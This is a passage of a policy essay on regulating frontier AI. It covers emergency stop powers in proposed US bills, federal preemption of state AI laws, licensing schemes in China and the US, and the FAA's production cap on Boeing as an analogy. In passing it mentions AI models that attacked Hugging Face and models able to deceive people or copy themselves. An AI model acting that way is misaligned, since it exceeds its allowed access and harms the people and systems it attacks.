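Suppose an inspector finds at 5 p.m. on a Friday that a model already on sale gives working instructions for making a biological weapon. No public source provides these instructions. Nobody has used them yet, but the risk is serious and imminent.

Homeland Security could not issue an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act, because no incident has occurred. The department's rules might by then require the company to have a plan for slowing or suspending the model when there is a credible risk. But if the company refused to act, the department could not use its emergency power until someone was hurt or the model did something else on the Act's list. It is less clear whether the Senate draft would apply, because the reports describe a power to block a model's release and this model has already been released.

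Under the FRONTIER Act, the inspector would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours, so by Monday evening. If the inspector called at once, Commerce could order the model offline that night. The department would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to fix the problem first, but it could skip this if it explained in writing why there was no time. The department would have to describe the danger in the order, state the conditions for lifting it and send a copy to Congress within three days. According to Anthropic, Lutnick's letter in June gave no specific details of the danger.

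The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and Commerce would have to decide within 30 days of the request. Commerce would bear the burden of proof, but the Secretary would choose the hearing officer. Apart from constitutional claims, no court could review the provisional order until Commerce issued a final one. If Commerce withdrew the provisional order first, or let it lapse after 45 days, no court could review it at all. The June order lasted 18 days, so Commerce could repeat it under this bill without court review.

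Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to go to court, and the model would stay online in the meantime. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, even at a weekend and without hearing the other side. If the final law allowed this procedure, a well-prepared department might have the model offline by Saturday. But it would need written evidence that a judge without technical staff could follow. If the inspector's report lacked detail or the danger were hard to explain, the case could easily run into the following week.

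Which delay matters more depends on how often such alarms are right. Suppose a dangerous model has a 1 per cent chance each day of causing a $10 billion disaster, and a judge takes three days to rule. The expected harm is $100 million a day, so waiting for the judge costs $300 million when the alarm is right. Suppose also that a needless stop costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day and lasts 18 days, as in June. An unchecked agency then wastes $180 million when the alarm is wrong. On these invented figures, the agency order is better if more than three in eight alarms are right. For a danger that could kill millions, it would be better even if almost all alarms were false.

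It would be better to combine the two approaches by letting an agency stop a model immediately, with an order that lapses after three days unless a judge confirms it. The agency could then stop a dangerous model without delay, and a false alarm would cost $30 million. None of the four proposals is known to work this way. Trahan and Obernolte could add this to the FRONTIER Act by shortening the provisional order and sending it to a judge instead of Commerce's own hearing officer.

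This assumes that judges would rule correctly, but they may defer to the government. MeriTalk reports that in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, while an appeals court in Washington declined to halt the department's restrictions. Under the two House bills and Anthropic's draft, cases would go to courts in Washington.

The FRONTIER Act carries a real risk of abuse because it would let the Secretary of Commerce issue orders without the agreement of the department's AI security official. The current Secretary belongs to an administration that has been fighting one of the developers all year. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are also investigating whether his family's links to Nvidia shares influenced his decisions on chip exports.

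The FRONTIER Act would limit abuse by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That could block another export-control letter like the one in June, but an official could try to avoid the limit by giving a different reason, such as foreign espionage. Anthropic's draft would go further. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, it would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model.

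If Congress passed both House bills without reconciling them, this clause could also take away much of Homeland Security's new power. The FRONTIER Act would override any other law that authorised such a restriction without expressly referring to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to it.

### Whether federal law should override state law

The FRONTIER Act, the Senate draft and Anthropic's draft would all override some state AI laws, but the Kill Switch Act would not. Congress had already fought over overriding state laws for more than a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and that a second attempt to block state laws, in a defence bill, also failed. In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan published a draft with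 a three-year freeze, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: publishing information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The override has no end date. A *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the override is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers. California could therefore continue its lawsuit against OpenAI under its business-practices and nuisance laws, but it would have trouble using a breach of SB 53 in the case.

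Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that developers should not have to follow fifty sets of rules. In MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Republican Erin Houchin warns that a patchwork of state laws would make the country fall behind China. Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, replies that states have protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. He has a point so far, since California and New York passed laws on frontier AI before Congress did.

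The federal rules would be stronger than the state laws in some respects. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, while the FRONTIER Act allows $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a month-long breach could cost $30 million. State attorneys general could also sue for these penalties. The largest developers would have to show an outside inspector that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a company to follow its own plan. States would mainly lose the ability to pass stricter rules later if the federal standard proved too weak or Congress failed to update it.

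A possible compromise is a federal floor, under which states may have stricter rules but not weaker ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for this in September, and Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from setting stricter rules than the federal standard. But a floor gives developers little of the uniformity they want, so the industry would have much less reason to accept a strong federal law.

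Anthropic's own position has attracted criticism. In June it told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, The American Bazaar (2026) reported. Its later draft law would override state rules, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* calls a contradiction. The two positions conflict only if the draft is not rigorous. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

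### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors must introduce it again. Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

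In September Obernolte hoped the FRONTIER Act would get a hearing in November and a vote of the full House in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), but that schedule no longer holds. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would keep stricter state laws. Lau and colleagues relay a report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lieu is drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Like Trahan's version, it would set federal minimum standards that states could exceed.

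The Senate talks look less certain. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but by 14 September they had not published a text. Thune and Cruz will lose control of the Senate's agenda in January, so Klobuchar will have less reason to accept an override of state law.

Even with a majority, Democrats need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, four more than the Democrats have. Trump can also veto a bill, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that he has resisted anything that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trahan's new version may satisfy her own party and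 still fall short of those numbers, particularly if Obernolte opposes it.

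## Licensing: permission before a model is built or released

Under the four proposals for stop powers, a frontier model stays on the market until the government finds a reason to remove it. Licensing instead requires the developer to satisfy an authority that the model is safe enough before releasing it or, in stricter versions, before training it. China already requires something like this for AI services offered to the public, and two American bills contain versions of it.

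The reversal matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. To stop a model for long under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to show a present or impending risk of catastrophe. Under licensing, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough, and the model would stay offline if there was doubt. The authority can also withdraw a licence if it finds that the developer no longer meets the conditions, without having to prove that the model harmed anyone.

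Licensing also makes it easier to deter developers from skipping tests. The developer in the first section's example gains $50 million by skipping its tests. If it needs the test results to get a licence, skipping them gains it nothing. It could release the model without a licence, but the chance of detection would rise from one in ten to near certainty, because anyone can see that a model is on sale. The developer could still fake the results, so the regulator has to check some of them itself.

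The standard of proof determines whether licensing blocks some models or all of them. If developers had to prove that a model had no dangerous abilities, no frontier model would get a licence. Bengio and colleagues thought the tests available in 2024 could not provide such proof. A workable licence has to accept some risk or specify tests that a developer can pass.

### China's registration of AI services

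China chose to specify the tests. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require any company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The filing is formally a registration, but in practice companies wait for the CAC's clearance before they launch, as Baidu did with its chatbot Ernie Bot in August 2023.

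A technical document of February 2024 describes the assessment. The company compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. In a sample of at least 1,000 questions, 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should. The 5 per cent limit stops a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

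Most of the 31 risks concern the content of answers, including subversion of state power and other violations of "core socialist values", as well as discrimination and breaches of privacy. The document also urges caution about models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these abilities. A model that could break into Hugging Face might therefore pass if it handled political questions correctly. The Measures also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered tests like OpenAI's in July.

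The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. A government can evidently process hundreds of applications a year when companies do most of the testing and the test is a list of questions. It is much less clear whether a government could do so if each application needed weeks of work by biologists or hackers.

The CAC can have an unregistered service suspended, and app stores help keep such services from the public. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the Measures took effect. Further rules, on services that imitate human personalities, took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. Companies have good reason to give up a single feature early when they need the CAC's permission for their main products.

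### Two American bills

US Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban AI that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After the pause, companies would need to submit plans to the department before development and obtain its final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These two requirements resemble the development and release licences that Anderljung and colleagues discussed in 2023.

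The ban depends on a definition that its sponsors have already changed. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence to include a system that matches people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet that test. Their later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that exceeds people across most domains. Both versions also cover a system capable of disempowering humanity, even if it is worse than people at many other tasks.

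A second ban covers what the sponsors call precursor characteristics. Roll Call lists these as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Banning systems that can help design such weapons is sensible. Banning those that can deceive humans is too broad unless the law sets a threshold, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the department would presumably have to set that threshold.

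The penalties are the most severe in any of these proposals. Sanders and Casar would subject companies to a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution and cancellation of the company's charter. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and the company could forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. These sanctions avoid Shavell's problem of firms that cannot pay, since the threat of dissolution deters a company worth $200 million as much as one worth $200 billion. For smaller breaches, the department could use the lesser sanctions Braithwaite recommends, such as withdrawing authorisation or ordering a system off the internet.

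The pause would last until the department's rules were ready, so a slow department would prolong it. Congress would have to fund the department, the Senate would have to confirm its secretary, and the department would have to hire people whom AI companies pay far more. A president who opposed the law could prolong the pause by neglecting the department, or end it early by approving weak rules. A fixed deadline would limit the risk of a long pause, but only if development could resume without the rules, which would defeat the purpose of the pause.

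Casar acknowledged another objection, that the United States should not pause without an international agreement. A licence can bind foreign developers that want American customers, just as China's registration binds those that want Chinese ones, but it cannot stop them from building a dangerous model at home. The bill would direct the government to seek a worldwide ban and to use export controls against foreign development, but neither is certain to work. How much this matters depends partly on the American lead. President Trump told the United Nations in September that the country was ahead of China "by a lot", as an argument for continuing to race. If he is right, a short pause is less likely to lose American developers their lead than he suggests.

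The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support the bill, one of whom considers existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of current development. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the bill's sponsors but told Roll Call that a "more measured approach" was needed.

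Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed something closer to that a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2938* (2025), would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, model weights and training data, according to PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

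Under the bill, a developer that did not take part in testing could not deploy its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. That minimum is less than 1 per cent of OpenAI's daily revenue. The more important limit is that developers must take the test but need not pass it, so the government would need some other power to stop a model that testing showed to be dangerous. The bill is therefore only partly a licence, because it shifts the burden of producing evidence to the developer but leaves the developer to decide whether to release the model.

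A good argument for taking this half first is that the department would learn how to test models before anyone had to rely on its verdicts. Within 360 days it would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on what it had learned, according to the text on Congress.wiki. A new licensing authority would have to write its rules before it had that experience.

Neither bill has left committee, and both expire when the current Congress ends in January. Mandatory testing also appears in a broad draft AI law from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which has sections on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and an obligation to participate.

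### Why charging for harm is not enough

Licensing is burdensome, so its supporters need to explain why a less burdensome tool would not work. Economists usually prefer to charge a company for the harm it causes and let it decide what to sell. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) find that this approach fails when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk.

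In a simplified version of their model, one developer can sell an AI system to N households. Each user gains u, and the developer can charge that full amount. Each user also imposes an expected harm h on every household and on the developer. Society gains from a release if u is at least (N + 1) × h. An unregulated developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases whenever u is at least h.

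If the government charges the developer for all the harm that households actually suffer, the developer expects to bear (N + 1) × h, and it makes the right decision if it agrees with society about h. But if it expects less harm than society does, it expects to pay less, and it will release some systems that society would hold back. If it is sure its system is harmless, the charge has no effect on its decision.

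Suppose a release is worth $1 billion, all of which the developer collects. The regulator estimates a 2 per cent chance that the model will cause $100 billion in harm, an expected loss of $2 billion. The developer estimates the chance at 0.5 per cent, so it expects to pay $500 million on average. It releases the model, even though society loses $1 billion on average if the regulator is right. Unlike Shavell's firms, this developer could pay in full, but it thinks it will probably not have to.

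The government could instead charge the developer before release, based on the regulator's own estimate. A $2 billion charge would stop the release but would not fix the developer's incentives during testing. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well, so it overestimates the value of running one and exposes too many people to the system. The regulator could correct this with a higher charge for optimists, but it cannot observe what a developer believes, so developers would pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

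Guerreiro and colleagues use two-stage approval to solve the problem. The regulator first decides whether the system is safe enough for immediate release or needs a trial, and how many users any trial should include. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to approve the system or withdraw it. Because the regulator sets these limits, it does not have to know what the developer believes. The policy also works when the developer has limited assets, a case in which charges for realised harm fail even if everyone agrees about the risk.

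The regulator has to balance what a trial teaches against the harm it may do. In the model, a trial with m users produces useful information with probability (m/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that guarantees a result and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how the chance rises with size. If a trial is worthwhile, the best number of users is

κ × (α × Λ × N/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Λ is the expected benefit of being able to decide with the information, divided by the expected net harm from each trial user. Suppose κ is 1 million, α is one half and Λ × N/κ is 0.8. The best trial then has 160,000 users and a 40 per cent chance of producing information. If optimism makes Λ look half as large again to the developer, it wants 360,000 users, more than twice as many.

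Financial regulators already use limited trials of this kind. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority created a "regulatory sandbox" in 2015 that lets firms try new products on small groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have followed. Several countries have also restricted self-driving cars to pilot areas before allowing wider use.

Frontier AI is a poor fit for two of the model's assumptions, that harm rises with the number of users and that withdrawing the system ends the harm. One of the AI models that attacked Hugging Face had no public users, and no regulator could have withdrawn the leaked copies of LLaMA. For dangers like these, a trial with a small group of customers comes too late, so the regulator would have to approve the developer's own tests or the training itself.

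In their model, Guerreiro and colleagues also measure success by society's beliefs about risk and assume that developers are never more worried than society is. That assumption is often plausible, but they note that leading researchers disagree about the risk. Geoffrey Hinton has warned of a threat to humanity, while Yann LeCun has called such fears overblown. If the regulator is wrong, a licence imposes its mistake on every developer. The case for licensing is therefore strongest where wrongly approving an AI model could do far more damage than wrongly delaying it.

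In the model, approval adds no delay beyond the trial itself. Real approval takes time, which could matter a great deal for companies that release new AI models every few months. Suppose a delay costs users and developers $10 million a day, and one AI model in 100 would cause a $100 billion disaster. A review that catches half of these dangerous models prevents $500 million of expected harm per model reviewed. That justifies a 30-day review, which costs $300 million, but not a 90-day review, which costs $900 million. The 90-day review would be worthwhile if it caught every dangerous model. Licensing can therefore be justified if reviews are either fast or very accurate, but an understaffed authority is likely to provide neither.

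Licensing can also protect the companies that already have licences. If an application costs $20 million, OpenAI can pay for it with a few hours of revenue, while a start-up with $50 million loses 40 per cent of its money. Guerreiro and colleagues say their model leaves out the risks of high compliance costs and regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to suit themselves. A size threshold can exempt newcomers for a while, but Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that a fixed computing threshold gradually covers more ordinary models and smaller firms. It can also miss powerful models, because developers can now greatly improve a model with further training after the first, most expensive stage. Ball would regulate the company instead of the model, which would also bring its internal systems and research practices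 under review.

### Licensing the overseers

Licensing depends on an authority that can judge a frontier model. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) doubt that governments can build one fast enough and suggest that governments license private regulators instead. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would be among the companies regulated, but the proposal dates from 2019, before Anthropic existed.

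Under this system, the government sets a target, such as a maximum rate of accidents or fraudulent transactions. It then licenses and audits private regulators according to whether they meet it. AI companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better methods, such as software that continuously samples and checks what a bank's AI systems do. They also think private regulators could operate in many countries, with a licence from each, which would make it easier to oversee foreign developers that agree to take part.

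The proposal's main advantage over industry standards is that elected governments choose the goals. Under industry standards, companies settle questions of value as well as technique. But the government must be able to tell whether a private regulator has met the goal. It can do this for fraud by counting fraudulent transactions every month, but it has no way to count catastrophes that did not happen, so a lax regulator of frontier models could have a perfect record until the first disaster. For these risks the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, and would need much of the expertise it was trying to do without. Hadfield and Clark accept that their approach will not suit every case.

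Ball proposes a voluntary version. Private bodies, authorised and supervised by the government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, people could not sue the developer under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, when customers cause harm by misusing its models. The developer would remain liable under other laws, such as consumer protection law. Protection from tort claims would not have helped OpenAI against California's suit, which concerns the company's own tests.

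The more a developer expects to lose in lawsuits, the more attractive the offer is. A developer that expects to pay $30 million in damages for misuse would spend up to $30 million on certification, while one that expects few lawsuits has little reason to join. The least careful developers may gain the most, because they expect the most claims. If the certifier cannot tell them apart from careful developers, the state will have removed a reason for caution and received little in return. Shavell found the same weakness in liability insurance when the insurer cannot observe how careful the insured party is.

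Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and related ideas have since appeared in legislation, including the FRONTIER Act, with its licensed inspectors. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, as proposed in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct to that agency. Later amendments may have changed the terms of both bills.

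Rules for auditors are necessary because developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take a mortgage security to whichever credit rating agency would grade it most generously, and the agencies gave top grades to securities that later collapsed. An AI developer could likewise choose the auditor most willing to certify it. A government could remove much of the temptation to be lenient by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on developers, though this would lose some of the competition that Hadfield and Clark value. Delegating checks to the regulated firm's own staff, as American aviation law allows, creates an even greater conflict of interest.

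## Boeing: enforcing safety rules against a firm that cannot be closed

Boeing's own employees carry out many of the safety checks that American law requires on its aircraft, but the company needs government certificates to build them. The government could in theory withdraw those certificates, but only two companies make large airliners in quantity, and both have years of orders waiting. Head Topics' *Boeing livre 524 avions commerciaux sur les dix premiers mois de 2026* (2026) puts Boeing's backlog at 6,979 aircraft at the end of October. Closing the company would leave airlines short of new aircraft and of spare parts for the ones they already fly. So when a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight in January 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed a sanction that would penalise Boeing without cutting off its customers, and it limited how many aircraft the company could build.

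### Boeing staff who act for the FAA

The FAA certifies aircraft in three stages. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate lets a company build that design, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate. The agency does not have enough staff to do all this work, so it authorises some companies to do part of it under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's ODA unit as an independent group that represents the agency within the company. Its members apply the FAA's standards, but Boeing pays them.

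This arrangement played a part in two crashes of the 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS reacted to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down. The FAA had left much of the safety assessment of MCAS to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the agency had known too little about the software to judge Boeing's assessment independently. Delegation was not the only problem, since Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

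The FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, but other ODA work continued with the same conflict of interest. The FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million because Boeing managers in South Carolina had allegedly put undue pressure on staff acting for the agency. The FAA (2025) reported a similar case at the 737 factory. A member of the ODA unit had found that an aircraft did not meet the standards, and a colleague from outside the unit pressed the member to approve it anyway to keep to Boeing's delivery schedule.

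### The response to the lost door panel

A panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 on 5 January 2024, but nobody died. Federal investigators found that the aircraft had left the factory without four bolts that should have held the panel in place, according to the Oman Observer's *Boeing can increase 737 Max production*. The day after the blowout, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type, according to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). It let each one fly again only after an inspection and any necessary repairs.

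On 24 January the FAA (2024) announced that it would not approve any increase in 737 MAX production or any new production lines until it was satisfied that Boeing had fixed its quality problems. This limited Boeing to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had built as many as 52 a month in 2018, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing's Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024), a staff memo based on documents from Boeing and the FAA.

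The FAA had already begun a special audit by then. From 8 January to 15 February, about 35 of its staff examined Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, and the Kansas factory of its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. Boeing failed 33 of 89 product audits, according to Axios' *Boeing 737 Max production plagued by numerous problems, FAA audit finds* (2024). The Senate memo reports 97 alleged violations by Boeing. In one case, a mechanic measured the gap around a door with a piece of broken ruler he kept in his wallet. He had done so for at least three years and was teaching his trainee to do the same.

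The FAA had been auditing the Renton factory at least 18 times a year, so regular inspections had not been enough. One reason may be that the agency usually gave Boeing a week or two of notice before a routine audit, compared with about 48 hours before the special audit.

In February the FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, gave Boeing 90 days to write an improvement plan. The agency reviewed progress after 30 and 60 days (FAA 2024), and Boeing delivered the plan on 30 May. The company promised better training, simpler instructions and closer supervision of suppliers. Whitaker told Congress in *Implementation of Boeing's Comprehensive Action Plan* (2024) that Boeing also had to choose measures of how well its factories were working, with limits that would trigger corrective action. The FAA told the Senate Commerce Committee that inspectors would check the results Boeing reported and that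 the agency would also use its own measures.

Whitaker set no date or numerical target for lifting the cap, according to The Irish Times (2024). This kept Boeing from focusing on one number and neglecting everything else, but it also left the company unable to tell how much improvement would be enough. A more lenient administrator could have lifted the cap without breaking any stated rule.

### How Boeing regained its freedom

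The cap made little direct difference at first, because the investigations and an almost eight-week strike kept Boeing's output far below 38 aircraft a month in 2024. Boeing reached the cap only in the second quarter of 2025, according to Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Its chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, then told investors he expected approval for 42 a month soon. The FAA's acting head replied that the agency had no current plan to lift the cap, as American Machinist's *FAA Keeping Cap on 737 MAX Rate* (2025) reports.

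In October 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to build 42 of its 737 Max jets a month, after FAA inspectors had reviewed the production lines (Fortune, 2025). In May 2026, it supported a rise to 47. AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that Boeing plans to keep raising the monthly rate by five about every six months. It is unclear whether a formal cap still applied in May 2026. AviationPros says the FAA lifted it in October 2025, while The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says output was still capped at 42. In either case, Boeing completed a review with the FAA before it raised production.

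Since then Boeing's own factories have limited production. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that the company has not made enough wings to hold a steady rate of 47 and has put off the increase to 52 until the second half of 2027. The FAA still controls part of that expansion. In November 2026 it added the 737 to the production certificate for Boeing's factory in Everett (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*), but Boeing cannot deliver aircraft from the new line there until the agency finishes an audit.

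The FAA separately returned Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. The FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue the certificates in alternating weeks from 29 September 2025. Over eight months the agency found similar production quality whichever of them issued the certificates, and in July 2026 it gave the task back to Boeing completely. This was a good test because it compared Boeing's judgement with the FAA's on the same kind of aircraft in the same period. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was making this comparison, and they may become less strict when it stops.

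The FAA has kept more of the difficult design work for itself. The FAA (2026) says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls and other novel or safety-critical features before it approved the smallest 737 MAX in August 2026. The largest version, approved in October, was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of a law Congress passed after the crashes, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026).

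There are some signs that quality has improved. According to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027* (2026), Ortberg said in October that Boeing had improved rework (the correction of earlier mistakes) in final assembly by 40 per cent since the start of 2025. This is the company's own figure, and nobody can separate the effect of the cap from the effects of the extra inspectors, the improvement plan and a change of management.

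### The sanctions in money

The FAA's fines were small relative to Boeing's revenue. In September 2025 it proposed $3.1 million, the most the law allowed, for hundreds of violations, including those connected with the door panel. Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, according to McGraw Hill's *FAA Seeks $3.1 Million in Fines from Boeing* (2025), so the company takes in the amount of the fine about every 25 minutes. Earlier fines were also small. The FAA (2019) proposed $3.9 million over faulty wing parts on about 133 aircraft, and in 2021 Boeing settled several cases for at least $17 million.

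The criminal case over the crashes cost Boeing far more. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly to airlines and victims' families, and prosecutors agreed to drop a fraud charge if it kept to the agreement for three years. The door panel blew out two days before that period ended. Prosecutors later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in 2025 they settled again for about $1.1 billion, including a new fine of $243.6 million and $455 million for Boeing to spend on its own safety, quality and compliance programmes. A judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

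The cost of the cap depends on how many aircraft Boeing could have built without it. A crude estimate is the difference between the 38 aircraft a month that the cap allowed and the 52 a month that Boeing built in 2018. Over the 21 months to October 2025, that comes to 294 aircraft, or $14.7 billion if a 737 MAX sells for $50 million. (The average aircraft in Boeing's backlog is worth about $88 million, but the backlog includes much larger models.) This estimate is too high, because Boeing could not reach even 38 a month for most of the period.

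A more cautious estimate counts only the months when the cap limited production. If Boeing could have built 42 a month from June 2025, the cap held back about 18 aircraft by mid-October, worth $900 million. Boeing did not lose those sales, because its customers were waiting anyway. If it received the money a year late and borrowed at 8 per cent in the meantime, the delay cost it about $72 million, which is still 23 times the fine.

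| Sanction | Amount | Equivalent in Boeing's 2024 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| FAA fines proposed in 2025 | $3.1 million | 25 minutes |
| FAA settlement, 2021 | At least $17 million | Over 2 hours |
| Criminal settlement, 2025 | $1.1 billion | 6 days |
| Criminal settlement, 2021 | $2.5 billion | 2 weeks |
| Cap, June to October 2025 | $900 million in delayed sales | 5 days |
| A further year at 38 a month instead of 47 | $5.4 billion in delayed sales | 1 month |

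On the cautious estimate, then, the criminal settlements cost Boeing more than the cap did. The cap mattered more to Boeing than the FAA's fines mainly because of what the company stood to lose if it did not improve (last row). The reporters Shepardson and Catchpole explain that planemakers receive most of a customer's payment on delivery. Boeing was deep in debt and needed that money. A fine would have been the same whether or not Boeing improved afterwards, but each month that Boeing failed to satisfy the FAA postponed more sales.

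The cap was also easy to enforce. The FAA was issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, so Boeing could not secretly sell a thirty-ninth aircraft. In Becker's terms, the chance of detection was close to one. The agency did not have to prove a violation in court before refusing to let Boeing expand production.

A cap should also weaken the motive for cutting corners, because rushing gains a company nothing once it has reached its limit. This worked poorly in 2024 because Boeing was still trying to reach its cap of 38, so its managers had as much reason to hurry as before. The Senate memo cites a Boeing survey from that May in which only 47 per cent of respondents agreed that schedule pressure did not lower their team's standards.

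Boeing lost almost $12 billion in 2024, and a much larger fine, of several billion dollars, could have taken money from the repairs the FAA wanted. An indispensable firm also has some power over its regulator, because the regulator needs it to recover. Whitaker's successor, Bryan Bedford, has said that Boeing's success is important for the country. In June 2025 the agency kept the cap even though Ortberg had publicly predicted a rise, which suggests that it could still resist some pressure. But Boeing had not yet formally asked for an increase, and it wanted only four more aircraft a month.

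### What a government could limit at an AI developer

The FAA's method required an output it could count, inspectors who could see whether quality was improving, and steps Boeing could take to get the restrictions lifted. Some of these conditions also hold for AI developers.

Computing power is the easiest thing to count. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of chips in data centres that are hard to hide, and a government could check a developer's figures against those of its cloud provider. But a limit on computing would become less effective as developers learned to do more with the same amount, whereas the danger from building 38 aircraft a month stays about the same from year to year.

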